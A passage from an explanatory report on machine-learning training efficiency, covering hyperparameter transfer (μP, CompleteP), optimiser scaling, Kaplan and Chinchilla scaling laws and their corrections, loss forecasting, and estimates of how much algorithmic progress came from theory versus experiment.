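The GPT-3 results suggest that it does. The model tuned with μTransfer did about as well across the researchers' tests as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, it scored 72.0% without examples, against 67.4% for the original model of the same size and 70.9% for the larger one. Taken at face value, matching a model with twice as many weights on the same amount of text is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.

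However, other differences between the two models complicated the comparison. The researchers had retrained the original model with its old settings as a baseline, but found after the experiments that it used a different form of attention from the new model. They also trained the new model in 32-bit arithmetic because it kept diverging in 16-bit, and they lacked the resources to rerun the baseline in 32-bit. The learning-rate schedules differed too, although the search on the proxy had led the researchers to the new one. The new model did worse than the original on one test. When given a few examples, it scored 74.7% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, against 79.1% for the original.

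Some improvement would fit the theory, since under the standard scheme no single learning rate suits both the outputs and the word embeddings of a wide model. In a test on small Transformers, a model of width 8,192 did better under μP than under the standard scheme, even when each used its best learning rate. But the gain may come from setting a separate rate for each layer, which engineers can do without μP. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everett and colleagues showed in 2024 that the standard scheme can match μP on Transformers if the learning rate scales layer by layer.

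Two of the companies building the largest models at the time did this work. Microsoft wrote in its blog post *µTransfer* that "our fundamental research enabled us" to tune networks too expensive to train more than once. It also predicted that the method would speed up research on models like GPT-3 and larger successors. Microsoft accurately presented the project as both basic science and a way to save money.

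### Use in large models

Most developers don't publish their training methods, so it is hard to tell how many use μTransfer. Cerebras, a chip company, said it used μP for some of its Cerebras-GPT models. The evidence that GPT-4 and Llama 4 used μP is indirect. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, which OpenAI staff had worked on, but the company did not disclose how it trained the model. Meta announced a technique called MetaP for setting hyperparameters in Llama 4. The name and purpose suggest that it is related to μP, but Meta did not publish the rules.

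Other developers don't use the rule. Seo and colleagues report that companies generally retune settings at every size when they train hybrid models, which combine Transformer blocks with state-space blocks (these need less computation to process long texts). Nvidia did so for its Nemotron-H models. The developers of Falcon-H1, a hybrid family with up to 34 billion weights, tuned 35 separate multipliers for different parts of the network, but mainly to keep training stable and improve performance, so this isn't evidence that they transferred settings from small models to large ones.

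Some engineers had already found partial substitutes for the rule. Google's T5 models, from 220 million to 11 billion weights, all used the same hyperparameters, whereas OpenAI had to lower the learning rate as its GPT-3 models got bigger. *Tensor Programs V* suggests that T5 could do this because it used Adafactor, an optimiser that makes each weight's step shrink as 1/√n with width n. That is closer to the correct 1/n than Adam's steps, which don't shrink with width at all.

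Seo and colleagues tested whether μP would also work on hybrids, where its theory does not apply because state-space blocks contain operations that the *Tensor Programs* method can't handle. Other theorists had derived a special version of μP for these blocks, but the original μP did better. Its best learning rate stayed the same from width 256 to 1,024 in all seven designs tested, while the best rate for the special version drifted in every design that contained state-space blocks. On a larger text collection, the special version's final loss was also 5–8% higher. The derivation of the special version assumes infinite width, a state that grows with the network and an exact formula that the usual software replaces with a simpler one. Both versions failed the coordinate check, so the check could not predict which would transfer. Seo and colleagues suspect that Adam's normalisation already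 does the balancing that the special rules were meant to do.

### Depth

Transferring settings to a deeper network is harder than to a wider one. In the 2022 experiments, transfer to deeper networks worked only for Transformers that normalise the inputs to each block, and the best scale for the initial weights did not carry over.

In a Transformer, each block adds its output to a running total. Rules for depth shrink these additions as the number of blocks L grows:

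hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L^(−α) · F(hₗ)

where hₗ is the running total after l blocks and F is what the next block computes. As with the terms that a unit adds up in a wide layer, the right exponent depends on whether the blocks' contributions cancel. If they are unrelated, α = ½ is enough, and if they all point the same way, α has to be 1. When a network goes from 16 blocks to 64, each contribution shrinks to a half with α = ½ and to a quarter with α = 1.

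*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) summarises the dispute over α. Theory limits α to the range from ½ to 1. Yang and others argued for ½ because it lets different blocks learn different features, but they found a defect when each block contains more than one layer, as in a Transformer. For any α below 1, the effect of each layer's weights becomes purely linear as the network gets deeper. Dey and colleagues therefore chose α = 1 for their 2025 rule, CompleteP, and reported that the learning rate transferred across depth with 1 but not with ½.

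In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) then found that hyperparameters transferred with both values, and that ½ gave a slightly lower loss on their largest model. They point to a small error in CompleteP's rule for one of Adam's settings, and note that the code released with the CompleteP paper did not follow the paper's recommendation for that setting. Shigida and colleagues conclude that nobody disputes transfer with α = 1, but that the case for smaller values is unsettled.

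Under plain gradient descent, the learning rate follows a different depth rule. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives that it should fall as L^(−3/2), where L is depth and each Transformer block counts as two units. A network four times as deep therefore needs one-eighth the learning rate. Other theorists had shown this for simple networks in 2023, and the paper extends the result to image networks and Transformers and confirms the exponent in experiments. Under CompleteP, the learning rate for hidden weights doesn't change with depth. The two rules don't contradict each other, because they assume different optimisers and different ways of shrinking the blocks' contributions, but an engineer can't use an exponent from one with the other.

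### Batch size, length of training and separate modules

Mlodozeniec and colleagues combined their version of CompleteP with rules for batch size and length of training. For batch size, they used the square-root rule for Adam, which is derived by treating training as a continuous random motion. They extended the calculation to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and found that the decay should rise by the same factor as the learning rate. Learning rates transferred well across batch sizes only with the correction.

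The researchers had less theory about the length of training. In their experiments, the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a run 16 times longer needs a rate 4 times lower. They noticed that this is equivalent to reducing the noise in the random motion and leaving everything else unchanged, and proposed that as the general rule. Their experiments supported this hypothesis, but they tested it with only one learning-rate schedule.

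Other groups have measured different exponents. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite a study by Bjorck and others that found values between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the size of the model. The rules differ substantially in what they recommend for a long run:

| Source | Best learning rate falls with training length as | Change for a run 16 times longer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | length^(−1/2) | ÷ 4.0 | measurement, then a theoretical argument |
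| Shigida and colleagues | length^(−1/3) | ÷ 2.5 | measurement |
| Zhou and colleagues (discussed below) | length^(−0.35) | ÷ 2.6 | fitted formula |

Apple's researchers also used transfer to tune learning rates, weight decays and other settings separately for 13 types of module (parts such as the attention weights or the embeddings), rather than using one learning rate for the whole network. Searching for these settings directly on a large model would take far too much compute. The search was difficult even on a small scale, because some combinations made training collapse without warning and random search mostly failed.

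A model with 50 million weights needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss with the best single set of values as with the separate settings. The researchers then transferred the separate settings to a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with about 420 times the compute. They report the speed-up as 1.32× in one place and 27% in another. Either figure is a useful compute-equivalent gain, but much less than 2.3×. The researchers don't know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or whether large models have less to gain. The settings came from a long experimental search, and theory provided the means of carrying them from one model size to another.

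### Weight decay and long training

The usual software for AdamW, the version of Adam that includes weight decay, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this shrinks the initial weights to 37% of their size after 10,000 steps. If the network becomes 16 times wider and the engineer divides η by 16, as μP requires, the same shrinkage takes 160,000 steps. The two networks' early steps still match, but the networks are no longer comparable late in training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct for this by making λ 16 times larger for the hidden weights.

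Research increasingly suggests that this correction matters a great deal. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that recent research indicates μTransfer works mainly early in training, and that engineers have to adjust weight decay to extend its effect. Kosson and colleagues titled their paper on the subject *Weight decay may matter more than muP for learning rate transfer in practice*.

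Seo and colleagues found that removing weight decay changed the loss of their hybrid models by at most 0.4%. Their test lasted only 2,000 steps, which they acknowledge is too short for weight decay to have its full effect, so the result isn't strong evidence against the others.

Long training also casts doubt on the assumption behind μP's rule for Adam that each weight's movements line up with its inputs. Without that alignment, dividing the learning rate by √n instead of n would be enough. Kosson and colleagues argue that the alignment μP assumes is wrong for much of training. Shigida and colleagues measured the alignment in nGPT, a type of Transformer that rescales its weights to a fixed length before every step, and found it was only partial. They chose an exponent halfway between the two cases, so the learning rate for hidden weights falls as n^(−3/4). At 16 times the width, this means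 dividing the rate by 8 instead of 16. The best learning rate transferred somewhat better than under μP. They used theory to decide which quantity to measure and how to turn it into an exponent, but the value came from the measurement.

### A fitted formula as a rival

An engineer can also ignore the infinite-width limit, measure the best learning rate for several small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Zhou and colleagues, mainly at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, compared this approach with μTransfer on a larger scale than earlier studies. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights.

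For the fitted formula, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion weights at several learning rates. They kept the standard scheme and used a single learning rate for the whole network. Each run covered about 120 billion tokens, and they extrapolated its loss to 500 billion. The best learning rates followed

η = 38.4588 · N^(−0.2219) · D^(−0.3509)

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. According to this formula, a model ten times larger needs a learning rate 40% lower, and ten times as much data calls for one 55% lower. For μTransfer, the group tuned a proxy with 2 billion weights and used the newer rules for depth, weight decay and length of training, including those from Apple. They did not simply test the 2022 version.

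The group then used each method to train two larger models, with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. The fitted formula gave better results than μTransfer throughout training at both sizes. After a final phase on high-quality data, the smaller model scored 43.51% with the formula and 42.23% with μTransfer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On a Chinese equivalent, the scores were 42.81% and 40.58%.

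Zhou and colleagues looked for the reason by repeating some of the original tests of μP. Under the standard scheme, attention scores and outputs in the Shanghai models did not grow out of control with width, unlike those in *Tensor Programs V*. The group traced the difference to QK-Norm, a recent addition that normalises the queries and keys before the network compares them. When they left it out of the calculation of the attention scores, the instability came back. QK-Norm had, in effect, already fixed part of the problem that μP was meant to solve. The group also tried separate learning rates for four parts of the network and found almost no benefit. The Apple researchers had found a benefit, but they had tuned many more settings in a different kind of model.

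This single comparison covers two target models of one architecture, with a learning rate that stays constant for most of training. The fitted formula needs measurements at several sizes, and it may fail beyond the range it was fitted to. Still, the comparison shows that engineers can get at least some of the benefit of μTransfer without the theory. They could still use this method under a restriction that stopped work on infinite-width limits.

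### A proof after the tool

Hayou posted his proof of learning-rate transfer in November 2025, 44 months after the full version of *Tensor Programs V*. The proof assumes a linear network trained by plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss, with the first and last layers held fixed.

The proof treats the network's output as a polynomial in the learning rate. A single training step adds to each hidden matrix a term proportional to η, so when the matrices are multiplied together the output contains powers of η up to η^L. Hayou shows that under μP the coefficients of η² and all higher powers vanish as the width grows. With a single training example, which has an input x of d numbers and a target y, the output after one step approaches

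f(x) = η · L · y · ‖x‖²/d

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the inputs. The loss is zero when f(x) = y, so the best learning rate is d/(L‖x‖²). If the inputs have an average square of 1 and there are four hidden matrices, the best rate is ¼ for any sufficiently wide network. Under the standard scheme, by contrast, the best rate falls towards zero.

After the first step, the higher powers no longer vanish, and no such simple formula exists. Hayou uses the master theorem from *Tensor Programs* to show that the coefficients still settle to fixed values as width grows. The best learning rate therefore settles too, as long as the loss in the limit has a single lowest point. For the first step, he also shows that the gap between the best rate at width n and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. In his experiments, the gap shrank faster than that above a width of about 1,000, and he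 can't explain why.

The proof did not change the recipe. Engineers had relied on experiments to support the claim it establishes, and they still do for Transformers trained with Adam. Hayou notes that other studies have had mixed results with μP on language models and image generators, though his additional experiments on small nonlinear networks trained with Adam did show transfer.

### From a scaling rule to a new optimiser

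Theorists later found a shorter derivation of μP using the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If each entry of a layer's output has size about 1, the output of a layer with n units has length about √n. For the entries of the next layer's output, which has m units, to change by a similar amount, the change ΔW to the weights between the two layers should have a spectral norm of about √(m/n), which is 1 whenever the layers are equally wide.

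This condition gives the same rule for Adam. On the first step with one example, Adam changes every weight by η, with signs that match the inputs, so the matrix of changes has a spectral norm of ηn, where n is the width. With η = 0.001 and a width of 4,096, the norm is 4.1, which matches the longer calculation's result for the change in a unit's sum. Keeping the norm constant as the width grows requires dividing η by n.

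The condition also suggests a different kind of training step. Suppose you want to reduce the loss as much as possible with a change whose spectral norm is no more than η. Any gradient matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains a strength for each direction. The best step is then

ΔW = −η · UVᵀ

which keeps the directions and discards the strengths. If the gradient has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, plain gradient descent moves 100 times further in the first. This step moves equally far in both. Mathematicians call it steepest descent under the spectral norm.

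Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, takes approximately this step for the hidden layers. It uses a running average of the gradients and approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. Its step size does not grow with width in the way that Adam's does, but the other scaling questions remain. Shigida and colleagues mention 2026 work on another type of normalised model, which was trained mostly with Muon and still needed a rule for depth.

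Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, claimed that Muon could match AdamW with about half the training compute, which would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 2 on the main training run. For a developer who trains only once, that would save far more compute than more efficient tuning can. Tests against well-tuned baselines found smaller gains. A new optimiser looks better than it is when the old one runs at a poor learning rate, and *Tensor Programs V* points out that many published baselines are hard to compare because researchers tuned them with different amounts of care.

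Spectral norm theory explains why Muon's step is sensible and gives its formula, but it does not predict how much compute the step will save. Researchers still depend on training runs to find that out.

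## What has research on scaling laws changed in training?

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, chose the size of a new language model using a scaling law they had fitted to smaller runs. The model had a quarter as many weights as their previous largest one and took about the same compute to train, but it did better on nearly every test. Developers now use scaling laws to divide compute between a larger model and more text, and to forecast the result of a large run from small ones. Theorists have also derived scaling laws from simplified models of training, but mostly after others had measured them, and these derivations have affected practice much less.

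### The best size for a given amount of compute

The usual formula for a language model with N weights, trained on D tokens, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Researchers find all five constants by fitting the formula to the results of training runs.

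A developer with a compute budget C can't choose N and D independently, because C ≈ 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, adding 1% to the weights would lower the loss by about as much as removing 1% of the text would raise it. Solving for N gives

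N = G · (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, a is ½. Size and data then both grow as √C, so the number of tokens per weight is the same at every budget. The best current estimates put it at about 20 tokens per weight, usually stated as "20 tokens per parameter".

The upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty is 10²⁴ FLOP. With D = 20N, training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so a developer with that budget should use N = √(10²⁴/120), or about 91 billion weights, and about 1.8 trillion tokens (D). With 100 times the compute, the developer should use ten times as many weights and tokens.

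### From bigger models to more text

The first influential estimate led to very different advice. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion weights, excluding embeddings. The loss closely followed power laws, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of weights reduced the loss by 5%, while the network's shape had little effect.

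The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training text as C^0.27, where C is the compute used for training. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer would build a model 155 times larger but train it on only 6.5 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

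Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. The most direct was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes at each. A model that is too small can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little of it, so the loss at each budget is lowest at a size in between. The researchers found that size for each budget and fitted a power law relating it to compute. The exponent was 0.49, and the other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.46.

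The nine budgets ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so none of these runs would have needed approval under MIRI's draft. The run that tested the result was much larger and used as much compute as Gopher's training. For that budget, the fits predicted that a model with 40 to 70 billion weights would perform best, so the researchers trained one with 70 billion and called it Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
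|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per weight | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute, as 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Layers | 80 | 80 |
| Width | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two compute budgets as equal because they count operations in more detail than the approximation 6ND does. Chinchilla has the same architecture as Gopher but half the width. The gain therefore came almost entirely from training a smaller model on more text with the same compute.

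Other changes also contributed to Chinchilla's improvement. The researchers switched from Adam to AdamW, which lowered the loss, and slightly changed the mix of data and how they split text into tokens. They had only two comparable runs at this scale. They also warned that because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, its training data was more likely to include passages from the text-prediction tests, so they gave more weight to tests such as MMLU.

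The fitted formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from the change in allocation. With the corrected constants discussed below, it predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher. A model of the best size could reach that loss with about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what Gopher used. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2, similar to the largest gains claimed for μP and Muon.

### Why the two studies disagreed

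Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they should have.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounts for very little. They reproduced the 2020 set-up with models of 5 to 901 million weights, then corrected one thing at a time. Kaplan's group had originally measured an exponent of 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for batch size, so the reproduction starts near 0.88.

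| Set-up (each row keeps the corrections above it, except as noted) | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and one Adam setting for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Kaplan's group left this layer out when counting compute, which understated the total by about 10% for the largest models but about 90% for the smallest. The group also set warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, to about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was longer than the ideal length of training for small models. The fixed batch size was a problem too, because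 the best small models finished after only a few hundred steps. All these choices distorted the results for small models most, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula using Kaplan's definition of model size, which leaves out the embeddings. Embeddings make up about half of a model with 10 million other weights but a negligible part of a very large one. Over the range of sizes that Kaplan's group studied, the rewritten formula gives an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every weight and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They attribute more of the disagreement to how model size was counted than Porian and colleagues do, but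 neither group found that the learning-rate schedule was the main cause.

An error in counting operations and poor settings on small models led developers to build models several times too large. Researchers found the error by measuring more carefully and did not need a deeper theory of learning.

### Corrections to Chinchilla

The 2022 study had a mistake of its own. Its third method, which fits the full formula for L(N, D), implied about 70 tokens per weight, although the same researchers had trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original figures, and fitted the formula again:

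L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With these constants, a is 0.51 and the recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per weight, in agreement with the other two methods. At 10²⁴ FLOP they give 96 billion weights and 1.7 trillion tokens. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that the mistake came from their fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the numbers small enough for the program to stop too early. The early stop also explains why their reported range for a was only 0.454 to 0.455. Such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

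*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the exercise, reading the figure more exactly, and again estimates a at about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times wider than the original's. The remaining uncertainty is small in practice. An error of 0.02 in a changes the recommended size by about 15% when extrapolating over a factor of 1,000 in compute.

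Researchers are still improving the formula. According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), a law fitted only to runs with one ratio of tokens to weights predicts runs with other ratios poorly. Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in such runs on average, and Kaplan's explained 50%. Chinchilla's formula adds the terms for size and data, while Kaplan's also raises the sum to a power. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both. On one collection of runs, the combined formula's error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of Chinchilla's.

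Accuracy at other ratios matters because many developers no longer aim for 20 tokens per weight. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimising the loss at a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it costs less to run. Suppose a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP trains 23 billion weights on 7.3 trillion tokens instead of 91 billion on 1.8 trillion. By the corrected formula, the loss rises from 1.960 to 1.979. A model of the best size could reach 1.979 with about half the training compute, but it would have more than 23 billion weights, so every later use would cost more. Developers who depart from the ratio can still use the formula to calculate how much the loss will rise.

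### Forecasting a large run

A scaling law also gives developers an idea of what a run will achieve before they pay for it. The best-known public example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the loss that more compute can't remove. None of the small models used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the large run began, without using partial results, and reports that it matched the final loss closely. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

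Loss is hard to interpret, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. Some abilities were harder to forecast from a trend. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, models had become less accurate as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

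OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The method also depends on good hyperparameters at every size, because badly tuned small models give the fitted curve the wrong slope, as the 2020 study showed. This is one reason to want hyperparameter transfer.

Forecasts save compute indirectly, by letting a developer compare methods on small models and abandon a bad one early. They don't reduce the compute that a given loss requires. OpenAI argues that knowing a model's abilities before training can also improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment.

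### Deriving the power laws

None of this explains why the loss follows a power law. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an answer based on geometry. Images or sentences fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the researchers treat that part as a smooth surface with d dimensions. A network that has fitted its training examples makes errors on a new input that depend on how far away the nearest example is. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, so the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d) and the loss as

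L ∝ D^(−n/d)

where n is typically at least 4. With n = 4 and d = 8, the exponent is ½. The same argument applies to the number of weights. In a different situation, where the data stay fixed while an already wide network gets wider, the loss approaches its limit as 1/width, whatever the data.

Bahri and colleagues tested these predictions on simplified models and small image networks. When they trained networks to imitate another network with random weights, the exponent depended on d as predicted. On standard image collections, they describe the relationship as "less clear". For language, with n = 4, Besiroglu's data exponent of 0.366 would mean that text has about 11 dimensions, while Kaplan's exponent of 0.095 would mean about 42. Much of that difference probably comes from the form of Kaplan's formula, which has no constant E, so these exponents don't yet test the theory.

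At least one group has used the theory to interpret its own results. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that MIST, a family of chemistry models, has an exponent of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data. The group concluded from the theory that its networks were already wide enough and that data had become the main limit. That conclusion may be useful, but theorists dispute the distinction it relies on. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues that the two kinds of exponent do not belong to separate regimes. In the models it analyses, the scarcest resource always has an exponent that depends on the data, and the others have an exponent of 1.

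Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, added training time. Their model resembles a wide network in the tangent kernel limit, where the error splits into components that decay at different rates. They assume that the strength of the k-th component falls as k^(−b). If the loss then falls as N^(−s) with model size, it falls as t^(−s/b) with the number of training steps t. The best use of compute keeps the two contributions in balance:

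N^(−s) = t^(−s/b), so t = N^b

Compute C is proportional to model size N times the number of training steps t. Since t grows as N^b, compute grows as N^(1+b), and the best size grows as C^(1/(1+b)). For b = 1.5, size grows as C^0.4 and steps as C^0.6. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 2.5 times larger and train for about 4 times as many steps.

In general, the model predicts that steps should grow faster than size whenever b is above 1. Bordelon and colleagues presented this as consistent with recent measurements, including Chinchilla's. But the clearest sign of such an imbalance in the Chinchilla study was the third method's exponents, 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data, and that gap disappeared when Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit two months after the Bordelon paper. The program that produced the original fit had stopped too early. This doesn't affect the mathematics,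 but it removes some of the evidence the mathematics seemed to explain. Bordelon and colleagues compared their model with experiments on small images and on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The model also leaves out feature learning, and they found that networks that learn features can have better exponents.

Paquette and colleagues worked out the best size for a similar solvable model in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). They found several phases with different formulas, depending on the exponents that describe the data and the task. In one phase, the best size grows as the square root of compute regardless of the exponents. This agrees with Chinchilla, but the paper came two years later, after developers had already changed the sizes of their models.

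These models have not settled the question for language. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct explanations of the data-dependent exponents, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how the theoretical models apply to large language models.

### Changing the slope

Theory would be far more useful to developers if it improved the exponent. When error falls as D^(−1/2), where D is the amount of training data, reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. If error fell exponentially, each halving would take only a fixed number of extra examples.

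Sorscher and colleagues showed in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that exponential improvement is possible in theory if a developer can rank examples by usefulness and discard the least useful. When they tested this on image classifiers with three datasets, including ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law. They also compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet and developed a cheaper one that needs no human labels and performed about as well as the best methods that use them.

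The difficulty is ranking examples well enough. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example generally fail when the developer keeps 30% of the data or less. The gains should be greatest with such heavy pruning, so these methods can't beat the power law. The image experiments show that the effect exists but don't establish a saving for language models.

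Theorists also hope to design better optimisers and learning-rate schedules. Simon and colleagues list theoretically motivated optimisers among the practical results of their field. Muon, the example with the strongest claims so far, is based on spectral norm theory rather than a solvable model of scaling.

### Which of these works are theory?

Simon and colleagues count scaling laws as part of an emerging theory, but class them as simple empirical laws, like Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler described the orbits accurately from observations, and Newton explained them decades later. The comparison suits the 2020 and 2022 studies well. Both groups used some theory to choose a formula, and Hoffmann and colleagues used calculus to find the best model size, but every constant came from measurement, and the 20-token rule is based on those measurements.

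Chinchilla counts as theory if the term covers any mathematical work that predicts how networks train, and theory can then be credited with a twofold saving on a model of Gopher's size. If theory must also explain the prediction, only the solvable models count, and so far they have either explained savings that developers already had or offered new ones that remain unproven on language models. μP developed in the opposite order, with the theorem coming before the recipe. Some researchers have done both kinds of work. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, co-led OpenAI's measurements in 2020 and co-authored *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* a year later.

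## How much of AI progress depends on theory?

The largest known improvement in training efficiency since 2012 was the Transformer, and its designers at Google found it mostly by experiment. In the most detailed breakdown, all the other improvements account for about 28% of the gains in language models, and only some of them came from theory. But the breakdown leaves out hyperparameter transfer, and it can't show how long engineers would have taken to find the same methods without theory.

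### Dividing up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million weights. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components were worth less than a factor of 2. They also trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and extrapolated the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. At that budget, they put the total gain over an LSTM at 3,360, which is roughly

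352 × 3.7 × 2.6

Switching to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the later rebalancing of model size and training text for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Because these gains multiply, the researchers use logarithms to measure each one's share of the total 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%. Rebalancing accounts for 16% and everything else for 12%.

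The Transformer's gain is so large because it grows with compute. In the experiments, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), so the compute-equivalent gain grows as C^0.39. With 100 times the compute, the gain is six times as large. Most other changes lowered the loss without altering the exponent, so their compute-equivalent gain is about the same at every scale.

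Rebalancing model size and training data also brings larger gains at larger scales, because the 2020 advice on model size became less accurate as compute budgets grew. By the study's formula, the gain from correcting it was a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. These estimates assume that developers followed the old advice exactly, which is unclear for many models. They also use the original Chinchilla constants, and with the corrected ones the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 2.4.

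Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a much smaller gain from the Transformer, a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of all the algorithmic gains they found over nine years. They fitted one formula to published results from 231 models, and in that formula Transformers could lower the loss only by a fixed proportion. The estimated gain therefore hardly changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Because compute budgets rose year after year, a gain that grows with compute can easily look like a stream of new inventions under a formula of this kind. Ho's group warned that their method could not reliably value single innovations. The two studies roughly agree on the gain from rebalancing, which Ho's group estimated at a factor of 2 to 4.

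Gundlach's experiments are better suited to estimating the Transformer's value, but the result is sensitive to how they are extrapolated. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and rebalancing accounted for most of the gain across that range, so that finding is more reliable than the estimated size of the gain.

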